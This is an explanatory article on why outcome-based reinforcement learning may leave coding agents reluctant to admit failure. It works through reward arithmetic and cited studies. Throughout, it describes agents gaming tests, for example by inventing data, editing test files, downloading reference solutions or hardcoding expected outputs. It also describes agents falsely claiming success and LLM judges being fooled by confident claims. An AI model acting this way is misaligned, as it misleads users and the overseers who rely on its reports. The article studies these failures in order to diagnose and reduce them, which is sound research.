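# Why outcome-based reinforcement learning makes agents reluctant to admit failure

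## What is outcome-based training, and what counts as admitting failure?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Much of this later training uses outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final result passes a check, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes outcome rewards as the standard approach at this stage.

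An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and read the results, and it usually ends its work with a message to the person who asked for it. When the work has failed, that message may admit the failure, claim success, or leave the result unclear. The outcome reward is the same in all three cases. After training a coding agent with this kind of reward, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* that a pass-or-fail reward encourages an agent to submit its work "at any cost" and to act confidently even when a solution is unlikely. They made this remark in their closing discussion and did not measure the effect, so it is best read as a practitioners' hypothesis.

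### How the training works

In the same project, Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a freely downloadable language model, and gave it bug reports from real open-source software, each with a set of tests for judging the repair. The model worked on each bug in steps, issuing a command and reading the output before choosing the next command, until it submitted its changes. Each complete attempt is called a run, and the model produced ten runs for every bug. A run scored 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 if it did not, minus a penalty if it went past a set number of steps.

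A raw score of 1 or 0 does not yet say how to change the model. The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each run with the others on the same task. It gives every run an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the run's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four of ten runs pass. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each passing run has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failing run about −0.82. The training step then makes the text of the passing runs more probable and the text of the failing runs less probable. Golubev and colleagues used a refinement of GRPO. Both the original and the refinement give every token (a word or piece of a word) in a run the same advantage, regardless of what that token contributed.

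The method improves performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the share the model fixed in one try rose from 11% to about 20% after ordinary fine-tuning on its own successful runs, and to 39% after reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a similar gain in mathematics. Its training sampled sixteen answers per question and rewarded correct final answers and use of a fixed answer format, without constraining the reasoning. Accuracy on a competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

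The advantage compares runs within a group, so it can't distinguish between runs that all get the same score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with imperfect automatic checks, notes that in its set-up, the advantages in such a group are all zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Golubev and colleagues dropped such runs, and in their second stage of training they also removed bugs that no run had ever fixed, because they thought these were probably unsolvable. So when every run fails a task, the model learns nothing from it, good or bad, about how to behave when it fails.

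Commercial models are seldom trained on outcome rewards alone. DeepSeek-AI added a later stage in which reward models, trained to imitate preferences between answers, scored general conversation for helpfulness and harmlessness. A habit in a finished product could therefore come from any of several stages, and any argument about its cause has to take that into account.

### What the reward depends on

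The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It can be a set of unit tests (small programs that check other programs), an exact checker for a sum, a second language model or a person. Each checks some part of what the agent left behind, and it matters which part.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing agents, uses the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that queries the database checks only for the reservation, not what the agent told the customer. Coding agents are usually graded with a test suite, which likewise checks the code and not what the agent said about it.

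In some training set-ups, the agent's final action doesn't state whether the repair worked. The agent that Golubev and colleagues trained, for example, ended a run with a submit command that took no arguments. *SWE-Master* (2026), another recipe for training coding agents, pushes agents towards submitting something on every run. It reports that agents sometimes failed to submit at all, and attributes this to underconfidence and to agents writing needlessly strict tests for themselves. Under its reward, a run that hits a limit on time or steps still has its code tested and earns a fraction of the usual reward. This makes engineering sense, since an unsubmitted fix is useless, but it also means that the recipe treats declining to submit, which is one way of admitting failure, as a defect to train away.

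Outcome-based grading also leaves out how the agent reached the result. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single verdict after tens or hundreds of steps gives little information about which steps helped, and it adds scores for intermediate steps to improve efficiency. The missing information also matters for honesty, because a run that tricked the tests gets the same verdict as one that fixed the bug.

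### One task and four ways to end it

In an invented but ordinary case, a user asks a coding agent for a script that downloads today's exchange rates for thirty currencies and saves them to a file. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and nobody has noticed that this sandbox has no network connection. The download cannot succeed. Four tests decide the reward. Two run the script's parsing code on a stored sample, and two check that the file exists and contains thirty positive numbers.

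Missing network access is a realistic obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, lists it among the impediments in its coding tests for deception and in training tasks where the company rewarded honest admissions. Training recipes have safeguards against broken environments. *SWE-Master*, for example, excludes tasks whose container, the packaged software for a run, fails to start. But a container that starts normally without a network connection would presumably pass such a check, and the run would count as the agent's own failure.

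The agent writes a decent parser, tries the download and gets an error. From there the run can end in several ways.

The agent might write that the script is ready, but that it could not fetch the rates because the sandbox has no connection, so the file does not exist. That is an honest failure report. It might instead write that it has downloaded and saved the rates, which is a false success claim. Or it might describe the parser and explain how to run the script without saying whether the download worked. A reader could easily take this silent ending for success, although nothing in it is untrue.

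The last possibility is a workaround, a route to a passing result that the user did not ask for or would not accept. The agent fills the file with thirty plausible rates recalled from its training data. Every test passes, but the user does not get today's rates. The run is a false pass, a failure that the grader scores as a success.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, compares two common ways of computing the reward. A sparse reward is given only if every test passes, while a dense reward equals the fraction of tests passed.

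| Ending | Tests passed | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure report | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| False success claim | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Silent ending | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Workaround with invented rates | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

The reward scores the workaround highest and gives the other three endings the same score. Partial credit doesn't separate those three either, because it rewards the half-finished script, which is the same in all of them. Under either reward, the workaround scores 1, just as a real success would, whether or not the agent admits that the rates were invented.

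A grader that reads the final message could in principle do better, but only if it compares the message with the state of the sandbox. A person or language model that mostly relies on the agent's account may believe a false success claim and reward it, in which case lying earns more reward than admitting failure. OpenAI gives this as one source of deception in its models, saying that training can teach them to trick fallible graders because successful deception earns a high reward.

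Graders can also fail a good solution because it is unexpected. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.5 solving a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the booking policy. The test marked this as a failure, although Anthropic judged the solution better for the user than the expected one. A workaround should be judged by whether the user would accept it, which a fixed set of tests often can't determine.

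### What admitting failure is, and what it is not

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measures failure disclosure, which is whether a model acknowledges that its attempt failed when it objectively did. The main task is Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. An exact checker determines whether each answer is right.

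Their transcripts contain three of the endings above. In one, the model tries several combinations, notes that the last equals −3 instead of 10, and concludes that "no exact solution turned up in this search". In another, it rejects two attempts and then submits an expression that equals 22 without comment. In a third, it says it has hit the target, writes out a line of verification, and then submits a different expression, which equals 15.

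All three answers are wrong, which is why Feng and colleagues treat disclosure separately from correctness. An agent that solves fewer tasks than another can still be the more useful one to supervise if it reliably reports its failures. Feng and colleagues also separate disclosure from calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. A calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. Calibration is measured over many predictions, often made before the result is known, whereas disclosure concerns whether the message about one finished attempt admits failure. The exchange-rate agent could have reasonably estimated a 90% chance of success at the start, but it should still tell the user that the download failed.

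The ability to fix an error is also separate from the ability to report it. Nothing prevents the exchange-rate agent from reporting the network problem, even though it has no way to repair the network.

Knowing about the failure is harder to separate from admitting it. In one response to a grid puzzle that Feng and colleagues also used, the model proposes a grid, checks the entries, finds a repeated value, declares the grid invalid and then says that its grid is wrong. A response can stop at any of these steps. When it stops early, an observer cannot tell whether the model missed the error or detected it and didn't write it down, and Feng and colleagues say the same of their silent cases.

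The natural measure of how often a model admits failure is the disclosure rate, the share of failed runs that end in an honest failure report. Feng and colleagues left out responses that hit the length limit before finishing and counted malformed answers as non-disclosures; both were rare. Their main detector searches the model's written reasoning for phrases such as "unable to find" or "closest". It agreed with human labels on 80 of 97 examples and never recorded an admission where the human saw none, so its mistakes lean towards undercounting. Many products hide or condense the written reasoning, so an admission there is weaker than one in the final message, which users read. The researchers also ran broader detectors that include admissions in the answer itself.

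Calling an agent reluctant to admit failure, then, means that its failed runs often end with something other than an honest report. The word does not imply embarrassment, fear or a plan to mislead. OpenAI's definition of deception similarly requires no motive and covers any response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. Some false success claims fit that definition, and some may be plain mistakes by a model that never checked its work. The immediate result is much the same for the user with no exchange rates, but the remedy may differ.

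The question is whether outcome rewards cause this behaviour, and what change in training would reduce it. The table of rewards doesn't answer this, because an honest report and a false claim get the same reward, 0 under the sparse reward and 0.5 under the dense one. Equal rewards give an agent no reason to be honest but, on their own, no reason to lie either. If outcome rewards do make agents less willing to admit failure, the cause must be elsewhere in the process. It could be what the passing runs have in common, graders who believe what they are told, or a gradual loss of the habit of admitting failure because nothing in the reward maintains it. The reluctance may also have been there before this training, since OpenAI allows that models may pick up some deception from the text they first learned from.

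## Why does another attempt or a workaround pay better than stopping?

An agent that hits an obstacle halfway through a task can stop and report it, try again, or look for a workaround. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, does not count it as stopping when an agent presents a workaround as a finished result. Under a pass-or-fail reward, stopping earns 0, while trying again or using a workaround might earn 1, so both have a higher average reward than stopping, however small the chance of success. Most of an agent's decisions come while it can still change the result. Once a run has failed, it gets the same score whatever the agent writes at the end.

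### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. The exchange-rate agent gets a network error and can't tell whether the fault is temporary. Another download attempt has a 0.1 chance of passing the tests. Filling the file with remembered rates has a 0.3 chance, because this version of the task has a stricter test that usually catches out-of-date figures. The expected reward of an action with a chance p of passing is

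p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so the workaround is worth 0.3, the retry 0.1 and the honest report 0.

Training can favor a workaround over stopping even if the agent never works out that the workaround has a higher expected reward. Suppose that a run earns 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, and that in a group of ten runs, three stop and report, four retry without success, and three fill in remembered rates, one of which passes. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the run that passed has a normalized advantage of +3 and each of the others has −0.33. Training then makes the successful workaround much more probable and the honest reports, like the failed retries, a little less probable.

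Small chances also add up over repeated tries. If each try passes independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% chance per try becomes 23% after five tries, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

Tries at the same task are rarely independent, since a permanent fault makes every try fail. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be permanent or temporary, and that each try has a 5% chance of success if it is temporary. After twenty failures, the probability that the fault is temporary falls from 50% to about 26%, so the next try has about a 1.3% chance of success. Most people would have given up by then, but the outcome reward still favours one more try because stopping has no chance of success.

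Han and colleagues make the same argument about coding agents in general. A reward based only on tests doesn't penalize long trajectories, so training may reinforce any behaviour that preserves a chance of eventual success, including repeated searches, speculative edits and repeated test runs. They call the result trajectory inflation. They deduce this from the form of the reward and offer it as motivation for their method.

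*SWE-Master* tracked the length of runs during training and found that the average number of turns rose gradually along with the reward. It attributes this to the agent learning to use more of its allowed turns for exploring and checking, which would be useful persistence. The trained agent fixed more bugs as the turn limit rose from 25 to 150, with little further gain beyond 125. Longer runs alone therefore don't show that an agent has become unwilling to give up.

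### The same choices scored by the user

The user of the exchange-rate script values the outcomes differently from the grader. Suppose a success is worth +1 to the user. An honest failure report is worth +0.3, because the user can fix the network and start again, and an unreported failure is worth −1, because the user will rely on missing or wrong rates. Remembered rates count as a failure even when they pass the tests, since the user wanted today's rates.

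| Choice | Average outcome reward | Value to the user if any failure goes unreported | Value to the user if the agent reports any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |
| Try once more | 0.1 | −0.8 | +0.37 |
| Fill in remembered rates | 0.3 | −1 | +0.3 |

Stopping and reporting the failure is worth +0.3 to the user, retrying without reporting failure is worth −0.8, and an undisclosed workaround is worth −1. The outcome reward reverses this order, ranking the workaround highest and stopping lowest.

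Most of the reversal comes from the missing report. An agent that tries once more and admits failure if that doesn't work is worth 0.37 to the user, slightly more than one that stops at once. With twenty independent tries at 5% each, the agent is worth 0.75 if it admits failure when they all fail, and 0.28 if it doesn't. The 0.28 is a little below the value of stopping immediately with a report, although the agent succeeds almost two times in three. In this example, an agent that won't report failure needs at least a 65% chance of success for continuing to be as good for the user as stopping immediately with a report.

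Even an honest agent can persist for too long. Suppose the user loses 0.01 on each try, in waiting time and computing bills. With even odds that the fault is permanent, as before, the user would want the agent to stop after the eighteenth failure, when the expected gain from another try falls below that loss. Under the outcome reward, stopping never becomes better than trying again.

### What limits the effect

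A step limit caps the number of tries, but an agent that stops before the limit still gets no reward. A penalty per step can make stopping worthwhile if it also applies to failed runs. With a penalty of 0.02 per try, the try with a 1.3% chance of success is no longer worth making. The step penalty that Golubev and colleagues used works similarly, though it doesn't apply to shorter runs.

*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to recover from problems, reduces the reward for a completed task by 0.02 for each step beyond the twelfth. A success at step 30 earns 0.64, and from step 47 onwards the reward stays at 0.3. Failed runs earn partial credit for the required actions they got right, with no deduction for length. An agent with no solution therefore loses no reward by carrying on, and a very late success still earns 0.3. A separate rule cuts the reward to zero after four identical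 tool calls, which discourages blind repetition but not varied attempts. *Bench2Robust* also notes that its reward gives no credit for correctly giving up.

Workarounds often do damage that the grader doesn't check for. *Learning What to Change* (2026) studied agents that teach students and update their records as they work. Before reinforcement learning on the paper's new reward, the agent passed a check on the content of its output in 169 of 180 trials. Only 92 trials left the records in the right state, and 84 broke a rule about side effects, such as a ban on overwriting a protected file or recording the same attempt twice. A reward based on content would count nearly all of these trials as successes. A reward that checks the records can penalise the damage, but only the kinds its designers thought to check for.

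Designers can also block the workarounds. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, lists the shortcuts found during development. Agents read the project's version history, which could reveal the fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. In 1.9% of cases they downloaded the reference solution. The defences include hiding the history while the agent works, blocking network traffic and withholding the tests until grading.

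These defences lower a workaround's chance of passing, but they don't make a failed workaround score lower than an honest stop. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, gives two examples. In one, an agent building a compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests and chose to submit with two known failures. In the other, an agent gave up on the compiler features after about 513 steps and wrote out the expected answers by hand. An anti-cheating scan caught the second agent, and both scored 0.

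To deter a workaround, the penalty for getting caught has to take the score below zero. If a workaround has a 0.3 chance of passing and earning a reward of 1, and otherwise gets caught and scores −d, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7d. This is below the 0 for stopping only if d is more than about 0.43. But a larger penalty also lowers the reward more when the detector mistakes a legitimate solution for a workaround.

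Another approach is to penalise bad habits while the agent works. *RLVP* (2026) tried this with a model that solved almost none of its bug-fixing tasks. Training on outcomes alone left the model's behaviour roughly unchanged. Adding penalties for repeated errors and untested edits, and credit for running tests and making productive edits, pushed the penalised habits towards zero. Productive actions rose to 6.5 per attempt in one training run and 11.4 in another, though *RLVP* acknowledges that part of this rise follows directly from the credit. The agents became more disciplined, but the credit rewarded more work, so it gave them no new reason to stop.

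### Why running out of time costs no more than reporting

Under a plain pass-or-fail reward, an agent that runs out of time or steps gets 0, the same as one that stops and honestly reports failure, so it loses nothing by continuing to try. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a method for training coding agents, gives 0 to any run that doesn't successfully submit a patch. An agent that declines to submit because it knows its patch is wrong gets the same score as one that crashes.

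Some training recipes discourage an honest report of failure more than running out of time. *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training agents to use tools, allows 20 minutes for each software task. It scores a run that goes over as 0 and excludes it from the model's update. A run that ends with an honest report of failure also scores 0 but stays in the update. If another run in its group passes, the report gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. The run that timed out has no such effect, so nothing discourages the behaviour that led to it.

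*SWE-Master* gives a run that hits a limit half the usual reward if it has fixed the bug. It introduced this partial reward because about 20% of runs hit a limit early in training, and 24.3% of the runs without a submission turned out to have fixed the bug. At that success rate, a run that hits the limit would receive about 0.12 on average, compared with 0 for an agent that stops because it has found no fix. Half credit does favour submitting a working fix early, but an agent without one has a higher expected reward if it continues to the limit.

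*SWE-Marathon* describes an agent that kept working on a language server, a program that helps code editors understand code, until its three-hour limit expired. Most of the required functions still failed. This looks like the result of rewarding another attempt more than stopping, but the run was chosen to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is or whether training caused it.

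### How well the argument holds up

The argument depends on the agent having stumbled on a workaround, or a lucky retry, during training. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, describe the extreme case, in which no run ever passes and learning stalls. A workaround that never turns up in training can't be reinforced either. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) gives the chance that a group of n runs contains both passes and failures, which group comparison needs:

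1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If every run in a group of eight tried the workaround, the chance p that a single run passes would be 0.3, and 94% of groups would contain the mix of passes and failures needed for learning. If only one run in fifty tried it, and nothing else worked, p would be 0.006 and about 5% of groups would contain that mix. A rare workaround therefore spreads slowly at first, even though a single pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.6.

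Agents don't always have to discover workarounds for themselves. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave four freely downloadable models information about weaknesses in a test grader, either in the prompt or through documents in earlier training. They then rewarded the models for passing that grader. All four learned to exploit it, and instructions not to do so delayed and reduced the behaviour without preventing it. The experiment shows how models respond to outcome rewards when they already know a workaround, but it is weaker evidence of how often they find one in ordinary training. The shortcuts recorded in *LEGO-RL* suggest that they find many.

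Models can carry what they learn this way over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a setting where they could tamper with the checker, then tested them on separate programming problems. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of reward hacking, or exploiting the grader, rose from 0.03 to 0.38. Part of the increase came from fine-tuning on example data before the reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning raised the rate further in every model.

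The case that training favours retrying over stopping is weaker than the case for workarounds, because the training algorithm compares whole runs rather than choices made from the same blocked position. Runs that contain retries have usually hit a problem already, so they are more likely to fail, and every retry in a failed run gets the same negative advantage. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined four models that solve maths problems by running code, and in all four, failed runs contained more retries than successful ones. The paper's main training method also gave longer runs more weight, and in 73.6% of training batches this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

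Penalising retries ought to train persistence away. In the main experiment, though, the rate of tool use stayed broadly stable. As training went on, failed runs contained more tool calls, and the calls became less likely to execute successfully. The penalty does not seem to reliably teach an agent to stop. The expected-reward argument probably works best when most runs in a group hit the same obstacle, such as a broken network. When good runs avoid the obstacle altogether, training mainly rewards avoiding it.

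*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives more direct evidence that outcome rewards discourage giving up. The researchers trained four small models on maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but on these problems that reply earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess could earn 1. On questions that had no answer, training cut the refusal rate by more than 80% in some cases, and afterwards no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of the three test sets.

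In that experiment, "I don't know" took the place of an answer, but an agent can usually spend its whole allowance on attempts and then report that none of them worked, without losing any reward. So the argument predicts that agents will persist and look for workarounds, but not that they will lie in the final message. Feng and colleagues' results fit this. They trained the same model twenty times, rewarding only success, and it admitted failure more often than the starting model after ten of those runs and less often after the other ten. However, their task was a puzzle answered in one response, so the results are weak evidence about long runs with tools.

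The best test would give a model infeasible tasks before and after outcome-only training, with a clear way to stop, and count its attempts before stopping. If the model stopped just as early after training, the argument would be wrong for that training recipe. If it persisted longer, but no longer than a copy trained with a penalty for each step, the lack of a step penalty would not be the cause.

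The closest existing evidence comes from models that had already been trained. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average rate of such workarounds from 33% to 38%. It also raised genuine success on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

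The researchers then let agents end the task by flagging it for human attention. On one set of altered tasks, workarounds fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when a task was infeasible, which may explain part of its drop. OpenAI describes that training as a change from o3, so o3's drop counts against a strong version of the argument, in which outcome rewards leave a model trying to pass by any means. Much of o3's persistence seems to have depended on having no accepted way to stop.

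## Why does the final message drift towards claiming success?

An exact grader gives an honest failure report and a false success claim the same score, but the final message can still change during training for three reasons. It can drift at random because the reward doesn't favor either message. Training can also make admissions of failure less likely because they appear in failed runs, which receive low reward. And some less exact graders give a higher reward for a convincing claim of success.

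### One group of eight runs

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier, which many reasoning models have since used. In a hypothetical group of eight attempts to fix a bug, three succeed. Of the five that fail, two end by honestly reporting failure, two end by falsely claiming success, and one ends silently.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 3/8, or 0.375. The original GRPO divides each run's distance from this average by the standard deviation, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division:

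A = r − m

Feng and colleagues used this version in their main experiments, also with groups of eight. Each success gets an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each failure gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the combined update always points from the average failed run towards the average successful one. Only the grader's verdict determines which group a run belongs to, so an exact grader puts both honest reports of failure and false claims of success among the failed runs.

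Now suppose the grader mistakenly passes one of the two false claims. Four of the eight runs then score 1, and the average rises to 0.5.

| Ending | Runs | Advantage with an exact grader | Advantage if one false claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3 | +0.625 | +0.5 |
| Honest failure report | 2 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| False success claim | 2 | −0.375 | +0.5 for one, −0.5 for the other |
| Silent ending | 1 | −0.375 | −0.5 |

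The false claims now average 0 and the honest reports −0.5. The honest reports have not changed, but the false pass has raised the average that training compares them with, which also reduces the credit for the three real successes.

If a false claim passes with probability q and an honest report never passes, the false claim's average advantage is higher than the honest report's by exactly q, whatever the other runs do. Training makes false claims more likely overall when q is greater than the pass rate of the other runs in the group. In this group the other six runs pass half the time, so q would have to exceed 0.5. If only one of the six had fixed the bug, q would only have to exceed about 0.17. A fallible grader therefore encourages false claims most on hard tasks, where real successes are rare.

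### When every run fails

In the extreme case, all eight runs fail. An exact grader then gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025), which proposes reusing earlier runs in training, notes that groups with identical scores are especially common when a task is much too easy or much too hard.

If the grader passes one false claim in this group of eight runs, the average reward becomes 0.125. The run with the false claim is then 0.875 above average, and each of the other seven is 0.125 below it. Training makes the false claim more likely and the other seven runs, including any honest reports, less likely.

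The original GRPO enlarges these numbers by dividing them by the group's standard deviation. In a group split seven to one, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the false pass gets about +2.65 and the other runs about −0.38. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out the same factor of nearly three for groups of eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the division gives the largest advantages to tasks on which nearly every run gets the same result.

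Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the difference between rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for agents, calculates that a lone success in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the other runs by 1.0 or by 0.1. That is about 3.9 times the advantage of a success in a group where half the runs succeed. If a judge scored one confident but wrong run a tenth of a point above the other failures, training would therefore reinforce that run as strongly as if the judge had wrongly given it full marks. *Rufus-Air* dropped the division because its rewards were noisy.

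A run can have a large advantage even when its group produces a relatively small update. According to Bay and Yearick, the size of a group's update under the original GRPO is proportional to the standard deviation, which is 0.33 for a lone pass in eight and 0.5 for an even split. Under Dr. GRPO, it is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, or 0.11 against 0.25. So, other things being equal, a group with a lone false pass has less influence than a group with four real successes and four failures. The false pass is still harmful because all eight runs in its group actually failed, so the group should have had no influence.

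Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems in Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight runs would be all correct or all incorrect. Some recipes, such as DAPO, discard these groups. But if the grader wrongly passes a run in an all-failed group, the group looks mixed and is kept, while all-failed groups that were graded correctly are discarded. If four of the eight runs claim success and each claim has a 10% chance of passing, 34% of all-failed groups will contain at least one false pass.

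### Blame on the words that admit failure

Even with an exact grader, words that admit failure appear almost only in failed runs, whereas words that claim success appear in both successful and failed runs. If the three successful runs in the first group also end by announcing success, the endings that claim success receive a total of 3 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = +1.125, while the two honest reports of failure receive a total of −0.75.

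Feng and colleagues checked 517 groups that contained both successes and failures, and found that credit assignment penalized failure reports in every group. When they excluded the reporting words from the penalty, the results were inconsistent.

The standard theory gives a reason to expect only a weak drift towards claiming success when the report comes after the work is finished. Suppose that at the end of a failed run a model writes an honest report 80% of the time and a false claim of success 20% of the time, and that either ending gets a reward of −0.375. Honest reports are penalised four times as often, but each penalty changes the odds only a quarter as much as a penalty on a false claim, so the two effects cancel on average. Bay and Yearick state the general rule that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the average direction of training unchanged. The credit for claiming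 success after real successes cancels in the same way, because the claim did not cause the success.

The cancellation fails when admitting failure also means stopping work. As the exchange-rate example showed, stopping gives up any chance of a reward, so training keeps pushing the model to admit failure less often. Feng and colleagues' puzzle may partly be such a case, since the model admits failure in its reasoning, before it submits an answer.

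An agent that learns to avoid writing "I can't fix this" halfway through a task could also become less likely to write it at the end, if it uses similar wording in both places. This reluctance would then come from the reward for persistence rather than from any reward for lying.

Blame also depends on how a recipe handles length. The original GRPO divides each run's contribution by the number of tokens in the run. If one agent stops and honestly reports failure after 5,000 tokens and another fails after 50,000 with the same advantage, each token of the shorter run gets ten times as much blame. Dr. GRPO removes this division. *What Broke & Why* supports the removal because the division gives longer wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. *Rufus-Air* keeps the division because its agents' runs last 30,000 to 100,000 tokens and the longest would otherwise dominate training.

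### Drift when nothing holds the message in place

The cancellation holds only on average, and each training step samples only a few failed runs. Five failures might include three false claims of success, or none, so the odds of a false claim shift a little either way. The next runs are sampled from the updated model, and nothing in the reward brings the odds back to where they began. The message can also change as a side effect of learning the task, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the report.

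Feng and colleagues tested this with a phrase that had nothing to do with failure, "Thanks for the question." They first fine-tuned the model on examples, half of which contained the phrase, whether or not the answer was right. When reinforcement learning began, the model used the phrase in 49% of its responses. The reward did not depend on the phrase, but the final rate of use ranged from 0 to 90% across 20 separate training runs.

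The researchers then tied the phrase to a cue. Every prompt ended with a marker, A or B, and the fine-tuning examples used the phrase only with marker A. The reward still didn't depend on the phrase, but at the end of training 19 of the 20 models followed this pattern perfectly. The experiment suggests that outcome rewards can leave a behaviour almost unchanged if earlier training has tied it firmly to something in the model's input.

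The cue for an honest failure report is the evidence that the attempt failed, which is harder to recognise than a letter in the prompt. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, failure disclosure varied less than the uncued phrase but more than the cued one.

Drift alone can go either way. The neutral phrase became common in some models and vanished in others, and honest reports could do the same. A general shift towards claiming success must have another cause that favours that ending, such as the link between admitting failure and stopping, or a grader that relies on what the agent writes.

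### Graders that reward a convincing claim

When a workaround, such as the file of remembered exchange rates, passes the tests, training also reinforces whatever the agent wrote in its final message, whether it claimed success or openly admitted the workaround.

The wording of the final message affects the reward only if the grader relies on the agent's account. A language model or a person may do this, and so may a training set-up that accepts the agent's claim that the tests passed.

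Developers use language models as judges where they have no exact check. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 1,019 runs by computer-use agents, which operate websites, phone apps and desktop software. The agents came from four model families. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. By these labels, 440 runs succeeded and 579 failed. The researchers asked 27 models to judge the runs from the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

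The judging prompt included a warning that the agent's history "may incorrectly claim success or failure", but the judges still accepted many failed runs. Accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common mistake and accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

Sun and colleagues also built a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. About 70% of these runs were failures, many of which looked like completed tasks. The table shows how often five of the judges made each kind of mistake. The last judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, is a small model that Sun and colleagues trained to evaluate runs.

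| Judge | Failed runs accepted, all runs | Failed runs accepted, hard set | Successes rejected, all runs | Successes rejected, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 30.3% | 8.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.2% | 50.0% | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 82.8% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 98.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 42.4% | 13.4% | 33.7% |

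Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on the hard set, at 69.7%, but rejecting every run would give the same accuracy. The average judge scored 52%.

If a judge made mistakes at GPT-4o's hard-set rates, and only false claims fooled it, the average reward in the first group of eight would be about 0.55. Real successes would average an advantage of +0.36, false claims +0.28 and honest reports of failure −0.55, so training would encourage lying nearly as much as fixing the bug. With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, false claims would average −0.03 and honest reports −0.34. Training would no longer make false claims more common on average, but it would still favour them over honest reports. This calculation is simplified, because some of the failures the judges accepted involved other errors, such as acting on the wrong item.

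Sun and colleagues tested what the judges relied on by altering the evidence. Removing the agent's reasoning and action text changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%, no more than the 6–9% that changed when the same judge scored the same run twice with some randomness. The researchers conclude that judges rely on the agent's own account, which is why a confident closing claim can fool them.

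This evidence is indirect because the text also contained useful information, such as what the agent had typed into a web form. Without the text, accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed only the agent's reasoning and kept its list of actions, 11.6% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A more direct test would change only the closing message of failed runs, from an admission of failure to a claim of success, and count how many verdicts flipped.

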